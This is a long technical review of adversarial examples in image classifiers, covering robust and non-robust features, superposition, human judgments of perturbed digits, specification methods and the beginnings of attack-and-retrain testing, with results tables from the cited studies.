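Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A measure of how furry an image looks would be one example. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, there are three definitions:

- A feature is **useful** if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, so that f tends to be high for one class and low for the other.
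- A useful feature is **robust** if that average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image.
- A useful feature is **non-robust** if the attacker can push the average below zero.

The theoretical model of Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, contains both robust and non-robust features. The strong feature has a usefulness of 0.90, which an attacker with ε = 0.06 can lower only to 0.84. The scaled average of the weak features has a usefulness of 0.95, which the same attacker can lower to −0.95. Ordinary training selects features only for their usefulness, so it favours the weak ones.

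### A training set filtered through a hardened network

If ordinary training uses whatever is useful, then a dataset in which only robust features are useful should produce a robust network without any adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues built an approximation to such a dataset from CIFAR-10:

1. Train a ResNet-50 adversarially, with perturbations of L2 length up to 0.5.
2. Take a training image x with label y, and pick another training image at random as a starting point.
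3. Adjust the pixels of the starting image for 1,000 steps, until the hardened network's last hidden layer responds to it much as it responds to x.
4. Give the result the label y, and repeat for every training image.
5. Train a new network on the results in the ordinary way, and test it on the original test images.

The hardened network combines the features in its last hidden layer into its scores, so after step 3 those features carry information about y. The rest of the image comes from a random starting point and should carry none. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary network instead.

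| Training method and images | Unaltered test images | Attacked, length 0.25 | Attacked, length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, filtered through an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, filtered through a hardened network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The network in the third row was trained without attacked images, yet it classified almost half of the attacked test images correctly at the smaller attack size. Attacks of up to 2,500 steps barely lowered that figure, though AutoAttack did not yet exist and so was not tried. Networks with other architectures showed the same pattern, so the training images were not simply an encoding of the first network's weights. But at an attack length of 0.5, training on the filtered images gave less than a third of the robust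 accuracy of adversarial training.

### Attacked images with the attack's label

In the second and more famous experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a chosen target class. The L2 length of the change was at most 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and at most 3 for a set of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes. They then labelled each altered image with its target class. In one version they picked the target at random. In the other they always used the next class in the list, so every altered cat image was labelled "deer". To a person, the labels look arbitrary in the first version and consistently wrong in the second. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels.

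| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine broad classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on either test. To see why the new network does so much better, suppose the first network recognises deer partly by a faint pattern in real photographs of deer. The attack adds that pattern to photographs of cats to make the first network return "deer". The new network is then trained on thousands of these cats labelled "deer", and it can learn to associate the label with either the cat's shape or the faint pattern. If it learns the pattern, it classifies real deer correctly because they contain the pattern too, but if it learns the shape, it classifies real cats as deer, which lowers its test score.

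The correct answers in the last row are therefore hard to explain unless real photographs contain patterns that people overlook. If the attack had exploited a quirk of the first network with no counterpart in real photographs, the new network would have learned nothing useful for classifying them.

The version with random targets is weaker evidence, because an attack can also add a trace of a visible feature. In a simple example from *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can move it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature starts out unrelated to the label, but every attack pushes it 0.1 towards the assigned label, and a network can learn from that. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that visible features could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy reached with random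 targets. The version with the next class as target avoids this problem. With two classes it swaps the labels, and the attacker can only move a dog labelled "cat" from −1 to −0.9, so the feature still indicates a dog.

The same idea would explain why adversarial examples transfer. Separately trained networks learn similar faint patterns from similar data, so an attack on one also works on another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images, and attacks designed for the first network most often fooled the designs that learned most from those images. Five designs are a small sample, but the trend matches the explanation's prediction.

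### What correct labels leave open

A network that relies on faint patterns still meets its stated specification, because it fits the labelled data and does well on new images from the same source. Neither the labels nor the loss specifies that the network should use ears rather than a faint texture as evidence. If the designers meant it to judge by shape, they left that requirement out of the specification.

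*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives a concrete example of this. Suppose someone alters every training image imperceptibly towards the next class but leaves the labels correct, so that a person checking them would find no mistakes. Pictures of birds now carry a faint pattern of cats and the label "bird", so a network that learns the pattern will call real cats birds. By symmetry with the last row of the table, it should return the shifted label for about 43.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

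Designers may not always want to forbid such patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether they are real aspects of the world or artefacts, and suggests that people may miss them because human perception is less acute or can't take in fine detail spread across a whole image. A faint texture could be a real sign of disease or the mark of one hospital's scanner, and in either case a network that relies on it could score well on test images from the same source as its training images.

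### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran also showed that attacks can succeed without relying on any useful pattern. An ordinary attack follows the gradient towards the target class, and that direction tends to include real features of the class. His attack pushes the attacked network towards the target while keeping ten other networks, trained from different random starting weights, on the true class. Any change that would fool all the networks conflicts with keeping the other ten on the true class, so the attack has to exploit weaknesses of the one network.

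He ran both attacks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 in the L∞ norm and repeated the relabelling experiment with the next class as target.

| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| New network trained on the relabelled images: gives the true class | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| The same network: gives the next class | 40.4% | 75.9% |

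The network trained on his examples learned the visible shapes, as a person would, because it could learn nothing else from the perturbations. Even with ordinary PGD, the new network followed the shapes more often than the faint patterns. With L2 perturbations of length 2.5, it followed the faint patterns more often (33.2%, versus 27.3% for the shapes). A network's preference for non-robust features therefore depends on the attack used to make its training set.

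Each image in Nakkiran's second counterexample is entirely black or entirely white, with no faint patterns. Pixel values are −1 or +1 plus random noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the images have wrong labels. A linear classifier can solve this task and withstand any change below 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to flip its prediction on almost every test image. To give one black image a different label from its near-identical neighbours, the network must learn a function that changes very steeply. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

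Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing faults such as overfitting will not by itself make a network robust. They also noted that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer to other networks, and that a network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary images. Both results are what their account of transfer predicts. The reply is fair, and the black and white squares support one of their points, since ordinary networks become fragile on that task only with the label noise.

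Nakkiran's objection to the definition is stronger. For any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust feature that matches it on all real images and differs only on other inputs, so every dataset has non-robust features under this definition. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their formal framework allows artificial cases, such as a robust feature mixed with useless noise. They answer that an attack would flip only the noise, so a network trained on the relabelled images would fail on real ones. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the formal framework.

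### Measuring the share of each kind

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, used an ensemble to measure how often each kind of failure occurs. For each attacked network, they trained four more from different random starting weights. They averaged the four networks' outputs on the original image and did the same for the attacked one. They then divided the distance between the two averages by the typical distance between the ensemble's outputs for real images of the two classes. A score of 1 means the attack changed the ensemble's output as much as replacing the image with a real one of the other class would. A score near 0 means the attack exploited a weakness specific to the attacked network, which they call an adversarial bug.

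To check the score, they applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to attacked images. Ordinary PGD examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Examples built by Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% returned to the true label. Real features should survive a flip or a crop, so these results support the distinction without relying on the ensemble.

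These are the shares of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that keeps the loss low when the weights change slightly.

| Network | ε = 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| SAM | 27.8% | 16.2% | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial training | – | – | 42.8% | 36.6% |

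On the ordinary network, small attacks mostly exploit bugs and larger ones mostly alter features. Bugs account for a higher share of the successful attacks on the hardened network, but far fewer attacks on it succeed. At an attack size of 5/255, its robust accuracy was 78.8%, so bugs affected at most about 9 test images in 100. The ordinary network's robust accuracy was 0.7%, and bugs affected about 14 images in 100.

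Crawford and colleagues also measured the smallest change that both fools the network and alters the features, as measured by the ensemble. This change averaged 0.013 in the L∞ norm for both ordinary and SAM-trained networks, and 0.051 for adversarially trained ones. SAM therefore removes bugs but leaves the features as brittle as before, while adversarial training makes the change needed to alter them about four times larger. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the increase was closer to twofold.

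The score would count a weakness common to every ResNet-50 as a feature of the data, because all five networks share a design, a dataset and a training method. Crawford and colleagues say that the two kinds probably lie on a continuous scale, and that the method may not suit designs whose behaviour varies a lot between training runs.

They also repeated the experiment with filtered images, and the outcome was less encouraging. The network trained on images filtered through a hardened network scored 42.2% at ε = 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Bugs could not explain the gap, because only 9.6% of the successful attacks at 8/255 scored below 0.1. When the researchers used the new network to filter images, the results looked much more like those from an ordinary network. Apparently it had learned brittle features from supposedly clean images. This weakens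 the 2019 conclusion that robustness can come from the data alone, since the same images can support robust or brittle features depending on how a network processes them.

### Superposition

One possible reason visible and brittle features are so hard to separate is that their representations overlap inside the network. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often treat each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with n units has room for only n perpendicular directions, but it can represent many more features if their directions overlap slightly and few of them are active at once. This is called superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples and perhaps the main one.

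The mechanism resembles the way small pixel changes add up. Suppose the direction for one feature overlaps with the directions for 50 others by 0.1 each. If an attacker raises each of the 50 by 0.05, the first feature appears to rise by 50 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.25. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and typically shift it by about 0.035. A network can learn to ignore interference that small, but an attacker can align the changes to produce the larger shift, and can do so again at each later layer.

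Gorton and Lewis tested this on a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstructs them. The network packs in more features when they are rarely active. The researchers trained 30 such networks at different levels of feature activity, and those with more superposition were more vulnerable to attacks of 10% of the average input length. Vulnerability dipped where features were paired up, with the two in each pair pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced how many features the network packed in, and features overlapped about twice as much in an ordinary toy network as in an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the overlaps probably matters as well as the amount.

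The evidence from a real network, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, is less direct. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active features. The autoencoders rebuilt activations more accurately for more robust ResNets. PGD attacks also raised the average number of active features in the last block from 126 to 351. But activations may also be easier to rebuild when a network has discarded detail and its activations vary in fewer directions, whether or not its features overlap. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not change superposition in a real network and measure the effect on robustness.

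Their account fits the relabelling experiment, because an attack that slightly changes many overlapping features leaves traces of real ones that a new network can learn. It can explain transfer only if separately trained networks overlap their features in similar ways. It also offers a reason why adversarial training hurts performance, since a network with less overlap has room for fewer features. This would affect small networks most, and Mądry and colleagues found that very small ones failed to learn and gave every input the same label.

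### Medical images

Whether brittle features are worth keeping depends on where the network will be used. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the relabelling experiment on five medical tasks with 32×32-pixel images, random targets and ε = 4/255. Networks trained only on the relabelled images reached a balanced accuracy (the average over classes) of 59.24% on tissue slides, compared with 11% for guessing, and 81.62% on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, compared with 50% for guessing. Random targets can allow the leakage that Goh measured, so visible features may account for part of this accuracy.

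They also trained hardened networks with TRADES and tested them on altered images, with blur, noise, changed contrast and similar faults.

| Task | Ordinary, normal images | Hardened, normal images | Ordinary, corrupted images | Hardened, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 88.55% | 76.08% | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans | 82.90% | 72.60% | 27.72% | 60.90% |

Across the five tasks, the adversarially trained networks scored 2 to 12 points lower than ordinarily trained ones on normal images, but they did better on corrupted images in every task except pneumonia. Their training did not include blur or changed contrast, so robustness to small L∞ changes carried over to other kinds of corruption. The comparison may overstate the benefit of adversarial training because, as Mouton and colleagues note, adding corrupted images to ordinary training might close some of the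 gap. They did not test images from other hospitals, which would be the best check on whether the brittle patterns reflect disease or equipment.

### Ordinary photographs that only the robust network gets right

Brittle patterns could also mislead a network when no attacker is present. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 unaltered ImageNet validation images. The ordinary network was more accurate overall, at 76.15% against about 70.4%, and it alone was right on 5,002 images. But it misclassified 2,140 images (4.28%) that the adversarially trained network got right. Zhang and colleagues attribute these errors to "natural jammers", their term for brittle patterns that contradict the true label.

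With fine detail filtered out, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of the 2,140 images correctly. The same filter lowered its accuracy to 85.1% on the images that both networks had got right. Grafting the fine detail onto other photographs carried over the wrong answer in only 0.17% of cases, so the detail had to line up with the rest of its own image to mislead the network.

The explanation is plausible, but the method of selection produces much of this pattern anyway. Any two imperfect networks will each get some images right that the other gets wrong. The ordinary network scores 0% on the 2,140 images because of how they were selected, so almost any alteration can only help. Comparing two ordinary networks trained from different starting weights would show how large such a set is when neither is especially robust.

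The same caution applies to what the researchers call a paradox. When they cropped 2% from the edges of every image, 738 of the 2,140 images left the set and 873 others entered it, so its size hardly changed. One would expect this if many of these images lie close to a decision boundary and the crop leaves both networks about as accurate as before. The sets also overlapped little between network designs, typically by less than 15% of their combined size. The errors therefore depend heavily on the particular model, and removing or relabelling the images would not address them.

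### Which explanations predict that adversarial training helps

The feature account makes the clearest prediction. Adversarial training evaluates each feature after the attacker has altered it, so a feature that the attacker can reverse becomes a liability, as with the weak feature in the two-weight model. Clean accuracy should fall, because the network gives up useful information. Ilyas and colleagues work out the effect for two classes that follow normal distributions with opposite means and the same spread. The best ordinary classifier weights each independent direction by its mean divided by its variance v. In a close approximation, training against an L2 attacker leaves the means alone and replaces v with

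v/2 + c + √(cv + v²/4)

where c is zero without an attacker and grows with ε. With c = 0.1, a variance of 1 becomes 1.19 and a variance of 0.01 becomes 0.137. The weight on the first direction falls by 16% and the weight on the second by 93%. The second direction was the brittle one, because a tiny step along it is large compared with the spread of the data.

Superposition also predicts that adversarial training helps, though it would use capacity that a larger network could more easily spare. The overfitting in Nakkiran's squares predicts a benefit for a different reason. Any two black images differ by at most 0.2 per pixel, so with ε = 0.1 the boxes around a correctly labelled image and a mislabelled one always overlap. No network can fit both labels in the overlap, and the compromise with the lowest loss is to follow the majority. But stopping early or correcting the labels would work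 as well on this dataset, without reducing accuracy.

The success of adversarial training therefore doesn't show which explanation is right. The comparison with SAM is more informative. If fragility came only from bugs, a method that removes bugs should have made networks robust at 8/255, but the SAM-trained network's robust accuracy at that perturbation size was 0.6%.

### Repairing the data or the model

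When a test of a specification finds an adversarial example, a quick first check is to try it on networks with other starting weights and designs. If they misclassify it too, the pattern they respond to is probably in the data. A stronger test is to train a new network on similar examples, relabelled with the classes the first network wrongly predicted. If the new network does well on unaltered images, the pattern predicts real labels. The stated specification then permits networks to use a pattern the designers may not want, and the designers have to decide whether it is legitimate. If it isn't, they can collect data in which the pattern no longer correlates with the label, or add a perturbation rule that makes it useless.

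An adversarial example that fools only one network suggests a fault in the model or its training, and SAM, earlier stopping or a fresh training run may be enough to fix it. Faults in the model are not always distinct from faults in the data. In Nakkiran's squares, the fault appears in the model but comes from wrong labels in the data.

The choice of attack can also bias the diagnosis. At ε = 8/255, only 0.2% of Crawford and colleagues' successful attacks on an ordinary network looked like bugs (faults peculiar to the model), yet Nakkiran's method found bugs at that size for 98.6% of images. Strong gradient attacks tend to change real features because those affect the loss most, so a tester who relies on them will blame the data for almost all adversarial examples and miss most of the bugs.

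## Human judgments of whether perturbations change the true label

Anyone who blames an adversarial example on the model or the data assumes that the altered image still shows what it showed before. Adversarial training relies on the same assumption, because it keeps the label y for every image in the perturbation set. Researchers can check this directly by showing people the altered images and asking what they see, but few have done so.

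### Why distance doesn't track meaning

A norm measures how much the pixel values change but not where they change. Tramèr and colleagues took an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch and replaced the bird with a pineapple, a change with an L2 norm of 19. Random noise with the same norm is imperceptible when added to the original photograph. A norm of 19 comes to about 0.05 per value if the change is spread evenly over a colour image 224 pixels on a side, but about 0.27 if it is confined to a patch 40 pixels on a side, which is enough to replace one object with another.

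Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that shifting an image sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but usually a large one in any of these norms. If the image is a white line on a black background, some pixels go from 0 to 1, the largest L∞ change possible.

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle O if every image of x's class is closer to x than any image of another class. In symbols, whenever O(x) = O(x₁) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x),

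dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)

A single exception makes the distance misaligned. The goldfinch example is an exception for the L2 norm, because the pineapple picture is no further from the original than the noisy goldfinch is.

Their lemma shows that an aligned distance is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Anyone with an aligned distance and one labelled example of each digit could classify every other image correctly by giving it the label of its nearest example. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can build an aligned distance by setting the distance between two images to 0 if they belong to the same class and 1 if they don't.

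The lemma rules out less than it may seem to, because alignment is a strict requirement that must hold even for the oddest 3 and the most 3-like 5. A training rule only needs a region around each image where the label stays the same, and designers may well find regions that fit better than a box. But no formula will determine in every case whether the label has changed unless it already solves the classification task, so people have to judge some of the images.

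### Digits that people read differently

Tramèr and colleagues ran their human study on MNIST, the only image task on which networks had achieved strong robustness within large norm balls. They built the altered digits without using any of the networks they meant to test:

1. Take a test digit, such as an 8, and collect the training images of other digits.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize those images slightly, which should not change what they show, and pick the version closest to the 8.
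3. For the L0 attack, find the pixels that differ by more than half the brightness range, group them into clusters, and copy over different combinations of clusters. An image generator scores how well each result matches the new digit.
4. For the L∞ attack, choose a suitable target digit (a 7 or a 4 if the original is a 1) and move every pixel towards it by at most ε.

The researchers made 100 images for the L0 norm and 100 for each of two L∞ radii. One of them also altered 50 test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the perturbation limit. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image gave it the same new label.

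| Attack | Images whose label changed |
|---|---|
| L0, automated (about 26 of 784 pixels) | 55% |
| L∞, ε = 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L∞, ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Everyone gave the same answer for 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two.

The steep rise between 0.3 and 0.4 makes sense because pixel values run from 0 to 1. At 0.4, an attacker can raise black to 0.4 and lower white to 0.6, so an added stroke can be almost as bright as an original one. At 0.5, the attacker could turn every digit into the same uniform grey image.

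The 55% and 21% figures may be slightly too high. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, the 2019 version of the study, has the same percentages in its table, but according to its text, only 48 and 14 images met the 70% rule for a new label. For the L0 attack, the text also lists 34 images that kept their label and 18 without a consensus, which add up to 100 with 48 but not with 55. The higher figures may include every image for which the most common answer was a new digit.

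The samples are also small. The 88% is 44 out of 50 images, all made by one person who knew the purpose of the study. If all the altered images went through the same round of labelling, each received only about five judgments. But the stated rule is wrong for a digit if even one image in the box is relabelled, and a better search could only find more such images. Apart from sampling error, these percentages are therefore lower bounds on how often the rule is wrong.

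### How ordinary and hardened networks answered

The researchers then ran several networks on the images whose labels had changed and compared their predictions with the new human labels. ABS is a defence that classifies a digit by fitting a generative model of each class. Binary-ABS does the same but first turns every pixel black or white.

| Network | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.3 | Agrees with people, ε = 0.3 | Agrees with people, ε = 0.4 | Agrees with people, L0 |
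|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 0% | 33% | 51% | 80% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 18% | 58% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 8% | 47% |
| PGD, L∞, trained at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| PGD, L2, trained at 2 | 1% | 5% | 19% | 27% |

Every hardened network agreed with people less often than the undefended one. At ε = 0.3, however, the comparison uses only about 21 images, so 33% is seven images. The choice of baseline also matters. In the 2019 version, the undefended network agreed with people on none of the L∞ images, and its 54% on the L0 images was slightly below the scores of ABS and the L∞ PGD network.

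In a second experiment, Tramèr and colleagues used PGD to train networks that differed only in training radius, from 0 to 0.4. The networks trained at larger radii agreed less often with people's labels for the L∞ images. The network trained at 0.2 had only 6% robust accuracy against PGD at 0.3, and it was less accurate than an undefended network on the relabelled digits with perturbations of 0.3 or more. Training therefore increased invariance errors beyond the training radius, even though it gave little robustness there.

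One network, trained for provable robustness, is certified to classify at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change up to ε = 0.4. It gave the original digit for 96% of the 100 automated images at that radius. It agreed with people on 63% of those images (60% according to the paper's introduction) and on 12% of the handmade ones. A network that always kept the original label would agree with people about as often, because people gave a different label to 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones.

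The proof is correct, but it guarantees the wrong answer on those images. If the handmade digits are typical, at least 75% of test digits have a certified box containing an image that the network must misclassify.

### Features that are too robust

An invariance error of this kind doesn't show up in ordinary testing. The 2019 paper gives the example of a classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the digit. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so rounding barely affects clean accuracy, and changes of almost 0.5 have no effect on the rounded image. But people can see a new digit drawn in dark grey that the rounding erases.

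The paper also describes a nearly perfect classifier with both kinds of error. It must decide whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or 1.3, but it measures the distance from the centre using only 490 of the coordinates. An attacker can cause an invariance error by starting from a point on the inner sphere and scaling up the ten ignored coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere, which leaves the classifier's answer unchanged. To cause a sensitivity error, the attacker can start from the outer sphere, scale down the 490 measured coordinates and scale up the other ten, so that the point stays on the outer sphere but the answer changes. Neither attack works from the other sphere, so an evaluator who tried only one would find no errors on one of the spheres.

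Tramèr and colleagues use a model like that of Tsipras and colleagues to explain why hardened networks can do well on test data and still ignore an input's meaning. The first feature is +½ or −½, and its sign determines the true class. The second feature is +1 or −1 and has almost nothing to do with the class across all possible inputs. But datasets are tidied up, after which the second feature might match the class 99% of the time. A classifier that uses only this feature has 99% clean accuracy, and 99% robust accuracy at ε = 0.99, because no change smaller than 1 can reverse the feature's sign. A change of just over ½ to the first feature reverses the true class without changing the classifier's output, so an attacker can make this classifier wrong on every input.

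One suggested real counterpart is the number of bright pixels in an MNIST image. It predicts the digit 8 fairly well and remains predictive under perturbations of 0.4, although it presumably has little to do with whether a digit is an 8. Adversarial training removes the brittle features that Ilyas and colleagues studied, but it can favour features like this one.

The proposed remedy is data augmentation, which means randomly varying the irrelevant features during training so that they stop predicting the label. In a test on digits, networks were trained against an attacker who first rotates and shifts the image slightly and then adds an L∞ change. This made high robust accuracy at large ε harder to reach, which is desirable because reaching it requires answers that people consider wrong. The networks also agreed with people more often, but those trained against large changes still agreed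 with them less often than an undefended network did. The method also requires designers to know which features are irrelevant, and this is part of the intended specification that they had not written down.

### From digits to photographs

Tramèr and colleagues argue that photographs have the same problem and that it will become visible once networks can withstand larger changes. If the objects in a dataset are small, a small L2 change can cover one up. They also cite other researchers' findings that an L∞ change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a shower curtain, another ImageNet class, and that L∞ changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people who label CIFAR-10 images. Two research groups had nonetheless tried to train CIFAR-10 networks to withstand L∞ changes of 32/255.

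The usual CIFAR-10 radius is 8/255, less than a twelfth of the 0.4 used on digits, so the digit study provides little direct evidence about it. When Bartoldson and colleagues had people relabel CIFAR-10 images attacked at this radius, about 7% of the test set no longer had a valid label. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports an informal test at the same radius, in which people at an EPFL lecture classified attacked images from a short list of classes. They overwhelmingly saw a road in an altered picture of a house and consistently saw a mountain in an altered picture of the sea, matching the attacked network's predictions. The short list may have influenced their answers, and a few examples cannot show how often attacks change what people see.

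*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which 330 people judged whether images had been altered, with 1/255 and 8/255 as examples of a minimal and a large change. This can show how visible a given ε is, but not whether the true label changed, because someone may notice heavy noise on a picture of a cat and still see the cat. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) defines a change as adversarial only if the true label stays the same, which excludes the house that looks like a road.

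Researchers do not need human labels if a program can compute the true label. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, generated pictures of curves and trained a network to detect whether a curve crosses itself. Each curve is generated from a list of parameters, so an attacker can alter the parameters and a program can recompute the label. After training on 66 million pictures, the network was 98.75% accurate. Attacks on the parameters lowered its accuracy to 94.8% at worst. Larger attacks reduced accuracy less because, although they changed more of the true labels, they also made many of the pictures easier to classify.

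Attacks on the pixels were far more effective. A change with an L2 norm of 0.15 cut accuracy to 12.86%. The program cannot recompute labels for arbitrary pixels, but changes this small are very hard to see, so the resulting errors are almost certainly sensitivity errors. Training with random pixel noise made the attack about 90% less effective, and most of the remaining errors were on curves close to the true boundary, which people also find difficult. Small perturbation sets can therefore expose real faults, even though large ones contain mislabelled images.

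Nobody has repeated the digit study on photographs at a comparable scale. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large changes that leave a network's answer the same, and calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes carries over to these large ones. The digit results suggest that robustness to small changes may instead make networks less robust to large ones.

### Rules that real attackers don't follow

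Norm balls can also misrepresent an attacker's abilities. Gilmer and colleagues looked for real situations that match the rules in defence papers and sorted possible rules by how much freedom they give the attacker.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with an undetectable change | No convincing case found |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | Streaming a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter |
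| Anything that looks like a real input | A disguise that fools face recognition while guards watch |
| Anything that carries the required content | Email spam |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone |

Well over fifty defence papers let the attacker change a random test image within a small norm limit, which comes closest to the first row. The usual justification is that an attacker could make faint changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues answer that the attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag on it, and that a car has to cope with missing signs anyway. They doubt that withstanding faint changes makes a classifier better if it misreads unaltered signs more often.

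This is a strong objection to defence papers that claim to improve security, but the researchers explicitly exclude work with other aims, such as better generalisation, from their criticism. Small perturbations are still a useful minimum test. A network that fails when an attacker changes each pixel by 2/255 will also fail under any looser rule that allows the same change. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that the network is secure, because the pirate can crop the video or film it off a screen.

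### Activation patterns instead of balls

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) replace the ball with a region defined by the network's neurons. They show a test image of a 1 that is 0.53 from its nearest training image in the L∞ norm, while an adversarial example is only 0.2 from that training image. A ball around the training image large enough to include the test image would therefore also include the adversarial example.

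Their method for a digit such as 1 has three steps:

1. Run all the training images of 1s through the network and record which neurons are active, meaning that their output is positive.
2. Keep the neurons that are active for at least 99% of the images and those that are inactive for at least 99%. Ignore the rest. The states of the kept neurons are the activation pattern.
3. Use a verifier to prove that the network returns 1 for every possible input that matches the pattern.

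The proof succeeded for the digit 1. The pattern matched 84% of the test images of 1s (959 of 1,135) and no test images of other digits. Balls around the training images covered none of the test images. When the threshold was raised to 100%, fewer neurons qualified and the pattern covered 99% of the test 1s, but it was too loose, since a single input could match the patterns for two different digits.

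CIFAR-10 was harder. The researchers combined patterns with balls for seven images that had known adversarial examples, and checked only one wrong class for each. At ε = 0.12, ten times the benchmark's radius, they verified three of the seven.

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, removed neurons that the proof didn't need. For the digits 0, 1 and 4, the patterns shrank from more than 700 neurons to about 500 and covered 97% to 99% of the test images. The estimated volume of the regions grew by a factor of a million to a billion. Because the images have 784 pixels, a region needs to widen by only 2.7% in each dimension to grow a billionfold.

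Patterns solve the coverage problem, because the stated rule applies to most new images of a digit. But the pattern comes from the network under test, so a proof shows only that the network's output is consistent with its internal state. If the network ignores a stroke that turns a 1 into a 7, both images can match the pattern for 1, and the verifier will certify the error. Geng, Le and colleagues acknowledge that the regions these patterns define contain both good and "garbage" images, and they found a test image labelled 7 that matched a verified pattern for 1. They treat the image as ambiguous, which may be right, but only people can judge whether it is ambiguous.

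The 2024 paper also estimated patterns for VGG-19, a large ImageNet network that current verifiers cannot handle. The patterns rejected every adversarial example tested. However, the attacks were designed only to change the network's answer, and an adaptive attacker would also try to match the pattern. Nobody ran the equivalent of Tramèr and colleagues' test for this kind of specification, which would be to show people images from inside the patterns.

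## Attacking, retraining and attacking again

A network that handles a known failure correctly after retraining may have learned the general rule it was missing, or it may have learned only to handle that one case. Testing it again on the same failure can't tell these apart, but a fresh attack can:

1. Attack the model and collect its failures.
2. Retrain the model on them, usually mixed with ordinary data.
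3. Run the original attack again, to check whether the known weakness has gone.
4. Let an attacker search or train against the retrained model, to check whether it has become harder to break in general.
5. Compare the model's performance on ordinary inputs before and after retraining.

Step 4 is an adaptive attack, like those that expose gradient masking in image classifiers. But the attackers in this section can play any legal move, write any sentence or insert any bytes that leave a program working, and they don't have to stay within a small distance of a given input. The true answer comes from a simulator, the rules of a game, a compiler's records or people, so wrong labels rarely cause these failures.

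### Searching for failures without retraining

DeepMind's 2018 searches mainly concerned the first step, attacking. They tested reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect a reward. *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, by Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, examined whether a high average score can hide kinds of situation in which an agent has failed to generalise. The agents had to find a goal in a three-dimensional maze. On most random mazes an agent rarely failed, and random testing almost never produced a maze on which it usually failed. A search over layouts did find such mazes, including the stripped-down ones described earlier.

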